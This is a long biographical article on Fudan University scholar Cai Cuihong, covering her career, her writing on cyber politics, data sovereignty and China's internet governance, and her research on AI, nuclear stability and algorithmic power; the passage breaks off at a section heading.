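# Cai Cuihong: Career and Work on Cyber Politics, US–China Relations and AI Governance

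## Education, posts and public roles

Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) is a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. She studies what she calls cyber politics, which covers how computer networks change political power and how states compete for power through them. She has written about the internet and world politics since 2001, cyberspace in US–China relations since about 2011, and artificial intelligence since 2019. She is also deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), a research and policy center that opened at Fudan in July 2025 with support from the Shanghai government.

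Readers outside China who look for Chinese views on AI governance find Cai's name fairly quickly, partly because she publishes in English as well as Chinese and writes opinion articles for China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper. She also works at two Fudan institutions with ties to government: CGAIG and the Institute of International Studies, which is a research partner of the Foreign Ministry. Her CV lists no government post, and she is best described as an academic who works close to policymaking.

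Her writing uses a few terms from security studies and computing. *Cyber sovereignty* is the principle that each state has authority over the networks, data and online activity within its territory. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which rival powers, especially nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or build up arms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

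Sovereignty is the most disputed of these, because many Western writers think it conflicts with common global rules. Wu (2026), a student journalist, asked Cai about this in the interview *AI and New Geopolitics*. Cai answered that the two work on different levels, with sovereignty settling who is responsible for data and infrastructure inside a jurisdiction and global governance coordinating between jurisdictions. Her answer leaves open the case of a company in one country that holds data on people in another, where both states can claim authority.

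### From biophysics to international relations

Cai received a bachelor's degree in biophysics in 1993 and a master's in 1996, both from Fudan University, according to the university's staff page *CAI Cuihong* (2022), which it has continued to update. She then worked in Fudan's Foreign Affairs Office until 2001, when she received a second bachelor's degree, in English language and literature, from Shanghai International Studies University. She received a doctorate in international relations from Fudan in 2002.

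The dates overlap, so she very probably did the English degree and a good part of the doctorate while working in the office. She was also already publishing on international relations, with two articles in 2001, one about new Western theories of globalization and the other about the internet's effect on international politics.

Neither the staff page nor its Chinese counterpart, Fudan's *蔡翠红* (2022), lists a doctoral supervisor for Cai. Between 2001 and 2006 she wrote four articles with Ni Shixiong, her closest collaborator in those years. Ni specialized in international relations theory at Fudan's Center for American Studies and advised doctoral students there. He is an obvious candidate, but co-authorship doesn't prove that he supervised her.

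Her scientific training shows in some of her early work. She published an article on biological security strategy in 2003 and a book chapter proposing a "quantum model" of the international system in 2004. She has since published more than a hundred articles and several books, nearly all on networks, data, technology or US–China relations, and neither earlier subject appears in their titles.

She has been a visiting scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2002), the University of California, Berkeley (2007), and Yale (2026). Her CVs don't name a department or host for any of these stays. An older version, Fudan University's *Cai Cuihong*, adds that in 2007 she was an invited fellow in a State Department program on US national security. The current page omits this. The fellowship shows that a Chinese scholar of American information security could then study US security policy with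 US government sponsorship.

### The Center for American Studies and the Foreign Ministry

After the Foreign Affairs Office, Cai moved to Fudan's Center for American Studies, where she still holds her chair. In *American Studies in China*, Sun, who was the center's deputy director when he wrote it, explained that Chinese scholars of American studies concentrate on US politics and US–China relations, whereas their American colleagues study their own country, with culture as a major theme.

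Fudan founded the center in 1985, with Xie Xide, a president of the university, as its first director. Sun calls it the first of its kind at a university in mainland China. It received some of its support from a US Agency for International Development program that assists schools and hospitals abroad. In December 2000, not long before Cai changed jobs, the Ministry of Education made the center one of the country's key research institutes in the humanities and social sciences.

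The center's members advise the government as well as teach. According to Sun, from about 2006 the center sent regular internal reports to some fifty government departments, including the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Commerce and the Taiwan Affairs Office. Its scholars also took part in "second track" diplomacy, unofficial talks in which academics can explore what diplomats cannot yet say. Sun described this work as semi-official because the scholars are free of the official line during such talks but keep close connections with the government. He had some interest in making his own institution sound useful, so his account is better evidence of what the center was for than of how much officials listened.

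According to Sun, the center was known for its work on regional security and arms control, the US Congress, Sino-American relations, American religion and international relations theory. Cai's specialism, the internet, was newer and not among them. The staff list in the Center for American Studies' *People* now includes a second scholar in this area, Wang Xiaofeng, who works on cybersecurity and cyber diplomacy.

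The center is part of the Institute of International Studies (IIS Fudan), which lists fifteen research centers, most of them devoted to a country or region and one still in preparation. Wu Xinbo, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy and US–China relations, heads both the Institute and the Center for American Studies.

The Institute is a key partner of the Foreign Ministry for policy research from 2025 to 2027. This status appears above Cai's CV because the Institute prints it at the top of its web pages. It is not a personal appointment, nor is it evidence that the ministry commissions or follows her work in particular.

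### Rank, teaching and recognition

Cai's CVs do not date her promotions, but news items from the Center for American Studies narrow down the dates. She was still an associate professor in June 2015, when the center's *蔡翠红副教授参加“柏林亚洲安全会议”* (2015) announced her trip to the Berlin Conference on Asian Security. The center's *Conferences* page lists her at the same rank in a November 2015 item on the 160th Bergedorf Round Table, but as "Prof." in February 2016, when she attended the 18th Asian Security Conference.

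Cai may have been promoted around the turn of that year. English notices can use "Prof." loosely, though, and the author note to her 2018 article on the geopolitics of cyberspace, *网络地缘政治*, is firmer evidence. It gives her rank in Chinese as 教授, full professor. She held the post by 2018, and probably by 2016.

Her paper for the Berlin meeting examined cybersecurity in the Chinese context, particularly changing ideas of cybersecurity, China's vital interests and its willingness to cooperate. Later in 2015, she published an article with nearly the same title in an English-language Chinese journal.

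In April 2016 she took part in a "Digital BRICS Conclave" in India and gave a speech at IDSA, a defense think tank in New Delhi, according to the Center for American Studies' *All News and Events*. (BRICS then meant Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.) She published an article on the opportunities and challenges of "Digital BRICS" in 2017. In October 2016 she returned to her main subject with a talk at Beijing Foreign Studies University on friction and cooperation between the United States and China over cybersecurity policy, according to the Center's *Prof. Cai Cuihong was invited to participate in the Inaugurating Ceremony* (2016).

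Cai supervises doctoral students at Fudan and teaches two graduate courses, one on cyber politics and international relations and the other on global cyberspace governance. In June 2025 she spoke for the faculty at the graduation ceremony of the university's school of international relations and public affairs. The speech, *蔡翠红教授在国务学院毕业典礼上发言* (2025), is in Chinese and English.

Cai has won two Shanghai awards for philosophy and social sciences, a third prize in 2012 for a paper on cyber politics in international relations and a second prize in 2016 for her book on political development in the internet age. Her CVs list no national awards. She also sits on the council of the Shanghai Association of American Studies. Her older CV lists her only as a member, so she joined the council later.

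Cai has contributed to the center's journal, 美国问题研究 (Fudan American Review), which the center founded in 2001. Her work appeared in its second volume, in 2002, and in several later ones. Wu Xinbo was editor-in-chief at the time of the center's 2020 call for papers, *《美国问题研究》征稿启事*. Cai's CVs list no editorial post at the journal. The editorial role she holds came with CGAIG.

### The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance

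CGAIG launched on July 26, 2025, at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025) names the Shanghai municipal government as the center's supporter, Fudan president Jin Li as its leader, and vice president Chen Zhimin as its executive director. The next day, two United Nations under-secretaries-general brought delegations to the university: Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and Armida Alisjahbana, who runs the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. Fudan called this its first high-level contact with the UN on AI governance.

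In *WAIC上的复旦智慧*, a later news report about the center's first year, Li (2026) describes Fudan as leading the project with strong support from the state as well as from Shanghai. Neither this report nor the earlier account gives a budget or explains what the support consists of.

The center's stated task is to help narrow the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Overview*, it does this through research, policy dialogue and training, drawing on China's experience and working with partners that include Global South countries. Its secretariat is in the Fudan Development Institute, so Cai's post there is separate from her chair at the Institute of International Studies.

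The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Research Team* page divides the work into four areas. The first two are rules and institutions for governing AI, and technical matters such as security risks and data systems. The third is capacity building and "public goods", meaning here tools and services that other countries can use. The fourth is the global agenda and international communication, including "international influence in the AI era", so the center's job includes making a case abroad as well as doing research.

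Its first-year output fits that description. At a forum on July 17, 2026, which CGAIG and Fudan hosted with Alibaba's cloud business as co-organizer, the center released an index that rates 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. It also released a report that tracks a year of AI policy worldwide and presents China's efforts to spread the benefits of AI as a working example of multilateralism. A third product, Mirror 2.0, is an AI system that helps reviewers check research for ethical problems.

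*Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), the account of the forum by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), also describes an international advisory board, which met for the first time the next day. Zhao Houlin, a former head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Nicholas Dirks, who runs the New York Academy of Sciences, co-chair the board. CGAIG is also a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI capacity. All this gives the center a real international presence after one year, but its report on its own forum can't establish how far it affects any rules.

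Cai is one of at least two deputy directors. Another is Jiang Changjian, an associate professor at Fudan's school of international relations and public affairs. Of the two flagship reports, Gao Qiqi, a professor at the same school, led the index, and Yao Xu, the center's secretary-general, led the one on policy trends. Cai presented the center's series of reports at the forum and released one of her own, on the Global South, the same day.

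She also presented its new journal, *Global Artificial Intelligence Innovative Governance*. Chen Zhimin is the editor and she is deputy editor-in-chief. The first issue covers UN governance of AI, the European Union's AI Act, the Global South, data security and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also covers how China can take part in global governance "in a more constructive manner".

It is unclear exactly when Cai became deputy director. Fudan's launch announcement mentions only Jin and Chen. China Daily ran Cai's *Empowering AI governance* (2025) ten days after the launch, so she was writing on the center's subject from the start, though not necessarily as deputy director. The Fudan Development Institute gave her that title in a March 5, 2026 notice about her article on China's approach to AI governance, *全球人工智能治理* (2025). She was therefore appointed within about the first seven months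 of the center's existence.

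## From information networks to cyberspace governance, 2001–2026

Cai changed her mind about the internet and the state. As a doctoral student, she thought networks were weakening national sovereignty. By 2018 she was writing about the growing power of states online, and her recent books are largely about how governments use that power, often with companies' help.

### Networks and the weakening of the state

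Cai set out her early view in *Analysis of the Impact of the Internet on Contemporary International Politics*, a four-page article in a Chinese journal in September 2001. International politics, she wrote, had grown up around territory and then spread to outer space. Cyberspace was the next extension, and it had two peculiarities. In principle any country could enter it, whereas only a few could afford rockets, and nobody could divide it along national borders. (She thought governments could divide outer space that way, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out.)

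She expected this to weaken sovereignty. Governments were losing control over the spread of information, which she called a hidden loss of sovereignty. World opinion reached citizens directly and put pressure on decisions that governments had once made alone. A country that depended on others for its information also became more vulnerable to them. All states faced these pressures, but those with advanced technology had more options, so developing countries stood to lose far more.

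Cai used the term "information hegemony" for the influence that a technological leader gains over other countries without breaking any rule of international relations. American companies were building global satellite networks, and most material online was in English. President Jacques Chirac wanted a French-language information highway, but Cai thought even France would struggle to escape English, because Americans had developed the basic technology and the world had adopted it as the standard. She even said that the harm to a nation's culture could exceed that of a war.

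Her forecast for the balance of power was less clear. She expected a "Matthew effect", in which strong countries pull further ahead because they gain most from new technology. She also thought that some developing countries would find it easier to catch up in information technology than they had in industry, and didn't say which effect would be stronger. China's own rise fits the second prediction, but the gap in AI capacity that CGAIG now works to narrow is more consistent with the Matthew effect.

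The passages on openness have held up worst. Cai predicted that international politics would become more direct, transparent, pluralistic and global. She wrote that people could now find information their governments had tried to block, and that blocking it had become very difficult. She also argued that bureaucracy and authoritarianism easily follow when a few people monopolize information, and that the internet was breaking that monopoly. China later built the controls at issue in the debate over her subsequent work.

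The article contains no data or case studies. Cai relied on examples and on other writers, among them Nazli Choucri, a political scientist who had introduced "cyberpolitics" to international relations the year before. Cai was still early, as the first scholars of cyberpolitics wrote mainly about domestic politics, according to Banta's *International Cyberpolitics* (2020). Cai also quoted the American senator George McGovern's remark that a new term, "information sovereignty", was entering the political vocabulary, and her later interest in data sovereignty starts at about this point.

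She was more cautious in a 2002 article on the internet and American diplomacy. She argued that online government documents and new channels for public opinion were making US foreign policy more transparent, but that digitizing documents was expensive, online information was often unreliable, and many Americans had no access to it. Her first book, *Internet and International Politics* (2003), returned to the broad subject, while *U.S. National Information Security Strategy* (2009) focused on one government. The narrower focus made sense because, by her account, the United States had gained most from the network and other countries had to accept its choices.

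### Cyberspace as a field of rivalry

In *Cyberpolitics in International Relations and Its Governance Dilemma* (2011), Cai turned from the effects of networks to the problem of governing them. By then, Google's dispute with the Chinese authorities, accusations of hacking and the American campaign for "internet freedom" had strained relations between Washington and Beijing.

In *Competition, Conflict and Cooperation* (2012), Cai traced these quarrels to the mismatch between states, which manage network affairs as sovereigns within their own borders, and the network, which runs openly across them. A search engine can offer the same pages everywhere, for example, while each government wants its own law to decide what people may read. Cai saw the United States and China competing over technology, cyber weapons, the right to set rules and the power to shape how others talk about cyberspace. They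 also had reasons to cooperate, because both suffered from cybercrime and neither wanted a conflict to escalate.

She worried about a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and prompt the other to respond. To avoid one, she recommended strategic trust between the two governments and acceptance of internet regulation and cyber sovereignty. Beijing already accepted cyber sovereignty, so the second recommendation would mostly have required Washington to change its position.

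In a 2013 article, Cai treated global cyberspace governance as an interaction of states, markets and society, and later described China's domestic system in similar terms.

She and Diego Dati then compared American and Chinese narratives of cyberwar in *Words Mightier Than Hacks* (2015), studying what people say about cyberwar rather than counting attacks. Her related Chinese article from 2014 examined who produces such narratives and why. This approach adds usefully to the security dilemma, because alarming talk can make another country's defenses look aggressive even when nobody has attacked. But studying narratives can't establish how large the threat is.

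Cai broke most clearly with her early work in a 2018 article on the geopolitics of cyberspace. In 2001 she had written that politics based on knowledge was gradually replacing geopolitics, the contest for power over territory. Now she disagreed with scholars who thought the internet had made states and geography obsolete. She argued that the network's physical structure has a location, that the people and organizations that use it do too, and that states have been gaining power over both.

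Cai then described how geopolitics works online in US–China relations. In her account, officials think about cybersecurity in geopolitical terms, and the barriers they put up follow existing political divisions. Disputes over sovereignty reinforce territorial thinking. Governments compete for power in cyberspace and build military forces for it, which raises the risk of conflict. Cyber issues also become part of older rivalries. Much of this holds up well, and it explains more than her 2001 picture of a borderless network. She blamed the trend on American leadership, although more than one government can militarize cyberspace and put up barriers online.

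Her proposed solution was a "community of shared future in cyberspace", a phrase that Xi Jinping introduced at China's World Internet Conference in December 2015. She had explained it at length in a December 2017 article, where she argued that the community already exists because networks tie countries together, so that they gain or lose together. She also addressed two doubts about China's position, one about its ambition to become a "cyber power" and the other about cyber sovereignty. *China and Global Cyber Governance* (2018) presented China's principles and the debates about them in English.

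In these articles Cai is partly an interpreter of official policy. In the 2017 article she presents interdependence as a reason to expect a community, but a few weeks later she described interdependent states that put up barriers and armed themselves. Interdependence gives countries a motive to agree on rules but does not settle whose rules they should accept.

Cai's work in this period led to *Cyber Politics in US–China Relations*, published in Chinese in 2019 and in English in 2021. It is the only one of her seven books to have appeared in both languages. In her 2012 article she acknowledged a national research grant for a project with almost the same name, so the book had been in preparation for years. Between the article and the book, she published *Political Development in the Cyber Age* (2015).

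### Who may demand a user's data

Data sovereignty is a state's claim to authority over data produced in its territory or by its people, including data stored abroad. Cai wrote about the concept in December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Cloud computing had made this a practical issue. The Australian paper *The Cloud and data sovereignty after Snowden* explained that a cloud company's promise of confidentiality doesn't stop outsiders in another jurisdiction from gaining some kinds of access. Some people called the resulting efforts to control where data is stored "data sovereignty", while others called them "digital protectionism".

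Cai (2014) gave three reasons why states would compete over large collections of data. Data has commercial value, it carries information over which states claim sovereignty, and intelligence services can use it to learn about other countries and make predictions. She warned of a new divide between countries that can exploit data and those that cannot.

Suppose a woman in Shanghai uses an app, and an American cloud company keeps her records on a server in Singapore. Chinese police and an American prosecutor both want the records for a fraud case. In an article on competing claims to data sovereignty, Tang Zheng (2025), a professor of international law at Wuhan University, discussed four grounds on which a state can claim authority, which in this case would support claims by different countries.

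| Ground | State with a claim | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Singapore | The company can move the records or split them between countries |
| Control of the data | United States | Neither the woman nor the server is there |
| Effects | China | A fraud can have victims in several countries |
| Place of the conduct | China, Singapore or the United States | Collection, storage and analysis may happen in different places |

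The American prosecutor probably has the easiest route. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, law enforcement can require technology companies to hand over data wherever they store it (Deloitte, 2024). The order goes to the company, so it matters little that the server is in Singapore. Chinese police can ask Singapore or the United States for legal assistance, which is slower, or put pressure on the company if it does business in China. Singapore can make demands of whoever runs the data center. If one government orders the company to release the records and another forbids it, the company has to disobey one of them or persuade one to relent.

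The example also shows that data sovereignty is not a uniquely Chinese idea. In *基于CLOUD法案的美国数据主权战略解读*, Huang and He (2019) interpret the CLOUD Act as an American data sovereignty strategy, which seems right regardless of what Washington calls it.

The woman herself may want neither government to see her records. Ran Congjing and Liu Yan (2024), also at Wuhan University, argued that this preference gives her no share in data sovereignty. In their view, people have rights over personal information and companies have practical power over the data they process, but only states can be sovereign. This keeps the concept clear, but it leaves the person with the most at stake dependent on a government to protect her, possibly from that same government.

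China could require companies to keep such records on Chinese soil, a policy known as data localization. This would strengthen China's claim to the records by putting the server within reach of its police, but an American company would still have to comply with an American order to hand them over. Moving the records to a company with no American ties would do more to weaken the American claim.

In a 2020 article on global data governance, Cai and Wang Yuanzhi, a research assistant at Fudan's law school, argued for rules that combine data sovereignty with data protection and economic growth. To balance the interests of people, companies and states, they proposed putting personal rights first in some cases, letting companies trade data as property in others, and allowing strategic use of data with the names removed. These proposals would help people in their dealings with companies, but they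 don't settle which government should get a person's records. For that, Cai and Wang looked to international rules that countries had yet to write.

Agreement on such rules will be difficult, partly because governments want different things from them. Cai and Guo (2023), in *Cross-Border Data Regulation in Geopolitical Competition*, attributed differences in regulation partly to states' preferences and competition for power. In her April 2026 interview with Wu, Cai said that the European Union prioritizes privacy, the United States has separate rules for different sectors, and China concentrates on data security and risks to the whole system. Her latest book, *Global Data Governance amid U.S.–China Strategic Competition* (2026), is about this subject.

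### The hybrid model

Cai's other recent books are *Global Cyber Governance* (2024), on international governance, and *Cyber Governance in China* (Routledge, 2025), on how China governs its own networks. Around 2024, she and her student Li Yuhua also wrote of a "deficit" in global digital governance, meaning that infrastructure, institutions and ideas had all fallen behind what countries needed.

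In *Cyber Governance in China*, Cai (2025) traces Chinese policy from the choice of a strategy to the institutions that carry it out, then assesses how well the system works. According to the publisher, she covers its strengths and deficiencies and asks why it differs from Western approaches. She calls the system a hybrid model, in which the central government sets the direction and private platforms and other organizations do much of the work.

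Generative AI is a simple example of this. The state decides what content is acceptable and which risks matter. A company has to meet content standards and pass a security assessment before it can fully release a chatbot. It therefore has to turn general instructions into filters, tests and staff procedures, which gives it some say over what the rules mean in practice, though it cannot choose to ignore them.

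Cai had developed much of this in 2021 with Dai Liting in *Evolution of Internet Governance in China*, which divided the history of the Chinese internet into a non-governmental stage, a stage of government control and a stage of coordination among many participants. Cai and Dai rejected the view, which they attributed to Western scholars, that the government dominates the system. Yet they also named "state centralism" as one of the system's three main features, alongside pragmatism and preemption. The two claims are compatible only if "dominates" means that the government does everything itself, and few critics' arguments depend on that. Cai and Dai also described a move from "prior control" to "panoramic governance", which sounds like wider supervision at least as much as looser control.

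Other scholars have found similar arrangements. Yik Chan Chin had already studied collaboration between the state, private companies and civil society in *Internet Governance in China* (2019). In *Governing Digital China*, the political scientists Stockmann and Luo use the term "popular corporatism" for a relationship in which the state, platform companies and citizens all take part. They try to explain how China could open up enough to build a digital economy while political control increased. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, Hendrix's (2026) interview with them, describes Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state.

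Cai has good grounds for saying that the Chinese government doesn't govern the internet alone. In a 2023 policy paper that China Daily published, the government itself credits businesses, social organizations and internet users with a part in the work. This agreement makes it important to ask what participation allows people to do, though it doesn't make Cai's description wrong.

The book has received little scholarly attention so far. Hou Lexuan reviewed it in January 2026, describing it as a "Chinese answer" to the problem of governing cyberspace. Hou is a doctoral student at Fudan and has published with Cai, so the review is not an independent assessment.

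### Censorship, surveillance and Cai's reply

Critics object that a system of this kind serves censorship and surveillance, however many participants it has. Decoding China's *Free and Open Internet*, a guide to Chinese political terms, describes a state that promotes the flow of data for economic gain while running a comprehensive censorship regime. In Ifri's *Cyberspace Governance in China* (2022), John Lee called China's regulatory system for cyberspace the most comprehensive in the world. He expected it to keep expanding and to give the Party-state more tools to monitor and control what happens on Chinese networks. Lee thought other countries might learn something from the system. But he also cited a Party journal's warning that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it overcame the obstacles the internet presented, which suggests that control is more than a minor purpose of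 the system.

Cai replied to this criticism when Wu asked how Western policymakers should understand the Chinese model. She said the emphasis on control "captures a real facet of the system" but explains too little. She described the model as "coordinated governance under multi-objective optimization", in which the state pursues security and technological capability together. As evidence of what the state can do, she said China had more than 4.8 million 5G base stations, about 60 percent of the world's total. She added that the digital economy had contributed roughly 40 percent of GDP in recent years, so regulators had to consider manufacturing and logistics as well as security.

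This is a good reply to the claim that control explains everything. A government interested only in censorship would have little reason to build so much mobile infrastructure or encourage so many online businesses. The size of the digital economy also gives officials a reason not to restrict it too heavily. Predictions of Chinese regulation based only on its political aims will therefore get some things wrong.

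However, the figures don't show that control is weaker than critics think. A dense mobile network can be just as useful to the police as it is to factories and shoppers. A large digital economy also doesn't show that regulation helped it grow, since some rules may have helped and others hindered it.

"Multi-objective optimization" also leaves open how the Chinese state chooses between conflicting goals, and Cai didn't say. In engineering, the phrase means looking for the best result on several goals at once. When the goals conflict, there is usually no single best result, so someone has to choose among options that do better on one goal and worse on another. If the state compromises on growth whenever political security is at risk, then control explains its hardest decisions even though it is only one goal among several.

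The number of participants in the hybrid model doesn't settle this, because companies and users can take part in censorship themselves. *How Do Users Get Involved?*, a thesis at City University of Hong Kong, examined "participatory censorship" on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. It covered a system for reporting posts, a scheme of user "supervisors" and a tool for annotating content. The government, the platform and its users collaborate in these systems much as one would expect from Cai's model, and together they moderate what other people may say. Some of this moderation may remove falsehoods that most readers would want removed, but it is still collaboration in control, so this evidence for the hybrid model also supports the critics.

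Cai's reply therefore corrects a narrow explanation but does not answer the moral objection, part of which she concedes. The 5G and GDP figures do not answer it either. To go further, she would need cases in which the goals conflicted and control did not prevail, such as a platform that refused a demand for data and kept its license, or users who got a content rule withdrawn.

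## Research on artificial intelligence, 2019–2026

Cai first wrote about AI in connection with nuclear weapons. She contributed a chapter to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman 2019), a collection of East Asian views produced for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She later studied the power that algorithms give the people who control them, and then who makes the rules for AI. By 2026 AI was her main subject. *Triadic Contest* (Cai 2026) added the European Union to the US–China rivalry she had studied for years.

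### How AI could weaken nuclear stability

Strategic stability was originally a Cold War idea about two nuclear powers. Cai argued in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that it had grown into "complex strategic stability", which involves more countries as well as conventional forces, cyberspace and economic ties. Her definition is realistic but rather loose. She even counts energy and diplomatic influence among the factors, so almost any shift in power affects stability. Her argument is strongest where it focuses on nuclear weapons.

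A nuclear power feels safe when enough of its missiles would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. China and Russia rely heavily on mobile launchers, which survive because they are hard to find. AI could combine data from many sensors, recognize the launchers automatically and guide weapons to them. A country with such launchers would then be less confident that it could retaliate, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. This could happen even if the tracking system didn't work well, as long as the country believed that it might.

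Conventional weapons could add to the danger, because better tracking and guidance might let them destroy missile silos, and leaders threaten conventional attacks much more readily than nuclear ones. Cai thought a country under such a threat might use nuclear weapons before it lost them, in response to a partly successful attack, or by accident.

She also expected governments to use force more often when autonomous weapons kept their own soldiers out of danger. Each mission could cause a misunderstanding. If a hacker crashes a reconnaissance drone, for example, the country it was flying over may mistake the crash for an attack.

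Fear of falling behind makes this worse, because it leads governments to pursue an advantage over their rivals even though stability would make them safer. Cai blamed American "cold war mentality" for much of this, but she also criticized Chinese experts who instinctively treat American actions as containment. If both sides think conflict is inevitable, their preparations may help cause it.

AI may also strengthen stability. It may improve early warning, which could prevent a launch based on a false alarm, and better surveillance can reassure each side that the other isn't preparing to attack. Cai concluded that the effects would be negative in most cases. But her tables mark each use of AI as good or bad for stability without estimating the size of the effect, and one big benefit could outweigh several small dangers. Her most specific forecast, that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence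 by 2040, comes from a RAND Corporation paper based on three workshops. She therefore gives a believable account of how AI could cause instability, but little evidence of how likely that is.

Cai and Dai (2022) used a model to examine the same question in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*. "Composite" is probably another translation of the Chinese word that Saalman rendered as "complex" when translating the 2019 chapter. That chapter already had the elements of a model, in which technology determines what countries can do to each other, their behavior increases or reduces the danger, and institutions gradually change both.

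Cai's argument changed in her work with Zhang Luyao. In *Escaping the Trap*, Cai and Zhang (2024) argued that faster information and new calculations of cost and benefit had altered the arms race itself, and that if the United States and China kept to their old tactics, they could fall into five traps that reinforce one another.

The other change concerned countries outside the main rivalry. Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, noted that military AI spreads easily because much of it has civilian uses and extra copies cost little. Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates can adapt technology from abroad, and Singapore and India can buy from several suppliers. The Netherlands and South Korea have influence because others depend on them for critical parts of the supply chain. This dependence can restrain the great powers, a stabilizing effect that gets little attention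 in the 2019 chapter. But as more countries acquire fast weapons, leaders in more places have very little time to decide.

### Human control of fast weapons

A missile-defense system may have to fire before anyone can take in what is happening. Cai told Wu in April 2026 that in such cases human control moves earlier, and the "gatekeeping" takes place in design and deployment. People choose a system's objectives, training data and rules of engagement when they design it, and decide where and under what conditions it may work when they deploy it. During operation, a person may have to approve every action ("in the loop") or may supervise with the power to veto ("on the loop"), but in the fastest cases nobody does either.

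Suppose engineers train a warship's defensive system on data about missiles, military aircraft and normal airline traffic. The captain expects a large attack and switches the system to automatic. A damaged airliner without a working transponder then descends steeply toward the ship because its pilot wants to land on the water near help. The system classifies it as a missile and fires.

On Cai's account, people did control this weapon, since the engineers chose the training data and the captain chose the setting. Such early control works when designers have foreseen a case, because the weapon then follows a rule based on their judgment. But neither the engineers nor the captain had decided anything about a damaged airliner, and the sailor who might have noticed something odd had no time to stop the shot.

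The engineers can say that the case was outside their specification, the captain that the system had passed its tests, and the sailor that she couldn't have intervened. Cai calls this diffusion of responsibility the fundamental challenge and wants accountability rules to keep up with the technology, but she didn't tell Wu who should be held responsible in such a case.

The captain is probably most to blame, provided he knew that the system could misjudge unfamiliar aircraft. A commander can't foresee every strange case, but he can expect some and avoid using the automatic setting near civilian air routes. If the developers hid the weakness or never tested for it, they deserve more of the blame. Whoever on board is at fault, the state that sent the ship should answer to the victims.

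### Algorithmic power

Cai's work on algorithmic power extends the problem of control from weapons to public life. In *Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance*, published in 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China), Cai (2026) named three ways this power works: control of data, delegated decisions and the setting of standards.

Cai defines algorithmic power as a structural dominance that states, multinational technology companies or international organizations gain by building algorithms into rules, decisions and the allocation of resources. She treats the algorithm itself as only a tool. This puts her between scholars who doubt that algorithms produce power and others who think algorithms have become an autonomous technology outside human control. Her view also keeps attention on whoever is using the tool, which helps in deciding whom to regulate.

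The power builds up in steps. An organization that holds the data can choose what to measure, and so which problems other people notice. Its software then ranks or scores the cases. Because the scores look neutral, officials tend to trust them and write them into procedures, which become habit with repeated use. When the system operates across borders, its categories can become informal rules for people who had no part in choosing them.

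One of Cai's examples is Project Jetson, in which the UN refugee agency combined data on climate, conflict and market prices to predict where people in Somalia would be displaced. The predictions let aid workers send supplies early, so the choice of data affects who gets help first. Cai notes that countries in the Global South have little part in such projects.

Her examples aren't always even-handed. She says China's BeiDou satellite navigation system supports climate monitoring, disaster warning and shipping, while the US National Security Agency uses algorithms to gain an intelligence advantage. BeiDou also has military uses, and by her own definition it gives China algorithmic power.

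In *On the Impact of Algorithmic Power on Human Security* (2025), Cai and Fudan doctoral student Guan Hang examined how algorithmic power affects individuals. They describe human security as freedom from four things: the fear of involuntary exposure, the fear of losing one's sense of self, a lack of choice and a lack of material resources.

A driver for a ride-hailing company could lose all four. The company tracks where he goes, which exposes him, and its app decides which jobs he sees, which limits his choice. Cai and Guan call this "conduct-shaping" because it acts directly on his behavior. "Context-shaping" works less directly, by changing the conditions in which he lives. For example, he may rely on machine-written text until it displaces his own way of expressing himself, or his rating may affect whether he can get a loan or another job.

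The article is mainly about companies that turn personal data into profit. Cai and Guan recommend giving priority to human security, better technology, mechanisms to cushion risks and market-based solutions. None of these specifically limits government, although Cai's 2026 definition includes states. A government that uses the same data to watch the driver could harm him at least as much.

### Who delegates to whom

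In 2025, Cai applied the principal–agent problem, an idea from economics, to AI. The problem arises when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may want something different, as when a homeowner hires a builder whose work they can't judge. Cai's 2026 article describes several principal–agent relationships.

Governments and international organizations are often the principals, and technology companies are their agents. A government may need a company's data and models to run a public service, but the company also wants profit and favorable rules. Cai says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft lobbied Brazilian policymakers in 2024, delaying the country's AI bill and weakening its regulatory power. The government also knows less than the company about how the system works. Cai points out that a "black box" is partly an information barrier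 that the company owning the model can control, while outsiders can't understand the result well enough to challenge it.

People also delegate decisions to software, which may only supply information, may rank cases and carry out part of the work, or may in effect make the decision. Cai puts Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify targets, in the last group. Intelligence officers check the names and a commander approves them, so humans still legally make the decision. In her view, however, the system narrows the choice so far that approval often just confirms its result.

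The comparison with an agent fits companies better than software, because a government can deter a company with fines or the loss of a contract but cannot punish a system such as Lavender. The people in charge have to rely on audits, limits on where a system may operate and human review of important cases, all of which Cai recommends. Review will help only if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the system.

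Cai (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, described similar problems worldwide. Rules are fragmented, technology and resources are concentrated in a few places, and countries differ greatly in their capacity to govern AI. The United States, the European Union and China are moving further apart in their principles and methods. Companies and standards bodies have become "quasi-governance actors", which lack a state's authority but make rules that others follow.

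Cai presented China's approach as an alternative that balances development with security and helps poorer countries build capacity. This may well give them more choices. But China is one of the few places where AI technology is concentrated, so a country that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one still has a principal–agent problem.

### The differentiated Global South

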